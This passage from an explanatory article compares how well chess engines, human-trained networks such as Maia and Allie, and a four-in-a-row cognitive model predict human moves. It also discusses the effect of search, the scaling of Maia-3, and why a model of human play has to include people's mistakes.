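| Leela, strongest version | 1,900 | 46.0% |
| Maia trained on players rated 1,100 | 1,200 | 50.8% |
| Maia trained on players rated 1,900 | 1,900 | 52.9% |

Chess sites often weaken an engine by limiting its search, but this doesn't make it play like a weak person, and its mistakes are usually different from a beginner's. Every version of Stockfish matched strong players' moves better than weak players' moves, and the deepest searches best predicted the moves of players at almost every level.

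The table doesn't show how well chess rules could predict people's moves, because Stockfish's programmers chose its weights to win games. Go researchers instead fitted the weights of their pattern models to expert moves, and the natural next test in chess would be to try something similar with Stockfish's old features.

Search was essential in the four-in-a-row model, but it lowered Maia's accuracy in predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. Maia learned from moves people chose after calculating, so further search probably leads it to better moves than those people found. The four-in-a-row rules don't include the results of people's calculation, so they need search to imitate it.

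Newer networks correctly predict more human moves. On 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, Monroe and colleagues report 51.6 per cent accuracy for the first Maia, using the version closest to each player's rating, and 57.1 per cent for Maia-3, released in May 2026. Allie, a network more than four times as large as Maia-3, reached 55.7 per cent, or 55.9 with search. Some of Maia-3's gain may come from using the preceding moves as input, which the first Maia didn't do in this test. In the 2020 study, adding those moves raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

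The upper limit on predicting human chess moves is still unknown. Versions of Maia-3 with 5, 23 and 79 million parameters scored 55.4, 56.6 and 57.1 per cent, so the gains were shrinking but had not stopped. These results also don't show how much of the gap between 41 and 57 per cent better rules could close, especially as the two figures come from different tests.

### Mistakes the model has to make

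A model of how people play has to include their weaknesses as much as their knowledge. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that their model predicted people's choices better than one that always played an objectively correct move. *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems* describes another weakness. People looking for a win in similar games concentrated on sequences that followed from their own last move, which saved effort but made them miss the opponent's winning moves. A psychologist's model has to include this habit, even though a programmer who wants strong play would remove it.

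The move-match rate does not always show whether a model has captured such mistakes. Suppose four players in ten find the right move and the other six each make a different mistake. A model that always picks the most popular move would get the best possible score, 40 per cent, but it would play better than the people it predicts because it would never make a mistake in that position. To play like them, it would have to choose each move as often as they do. Predicting strong players' moves does not guarantee strong play either, as the blunders of Coulom's Go program showed.

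The strength of the four-in-a-row model depends little on its features. To create opponents for their experiments, van Opheusden and colleagues took versions fitted to individual people and doubled the search, halved the noise or halved the share of ignored patterns. They selected 30 opponents, ranging from slightly weaker than the worst participant to slightly stronger than the best. When they kept the same five features but removed the noise, stopped the program from ignoring patterns or discarding moves, and allowed 200,000 rounds of search, it found the result of perfect play in almost every position.
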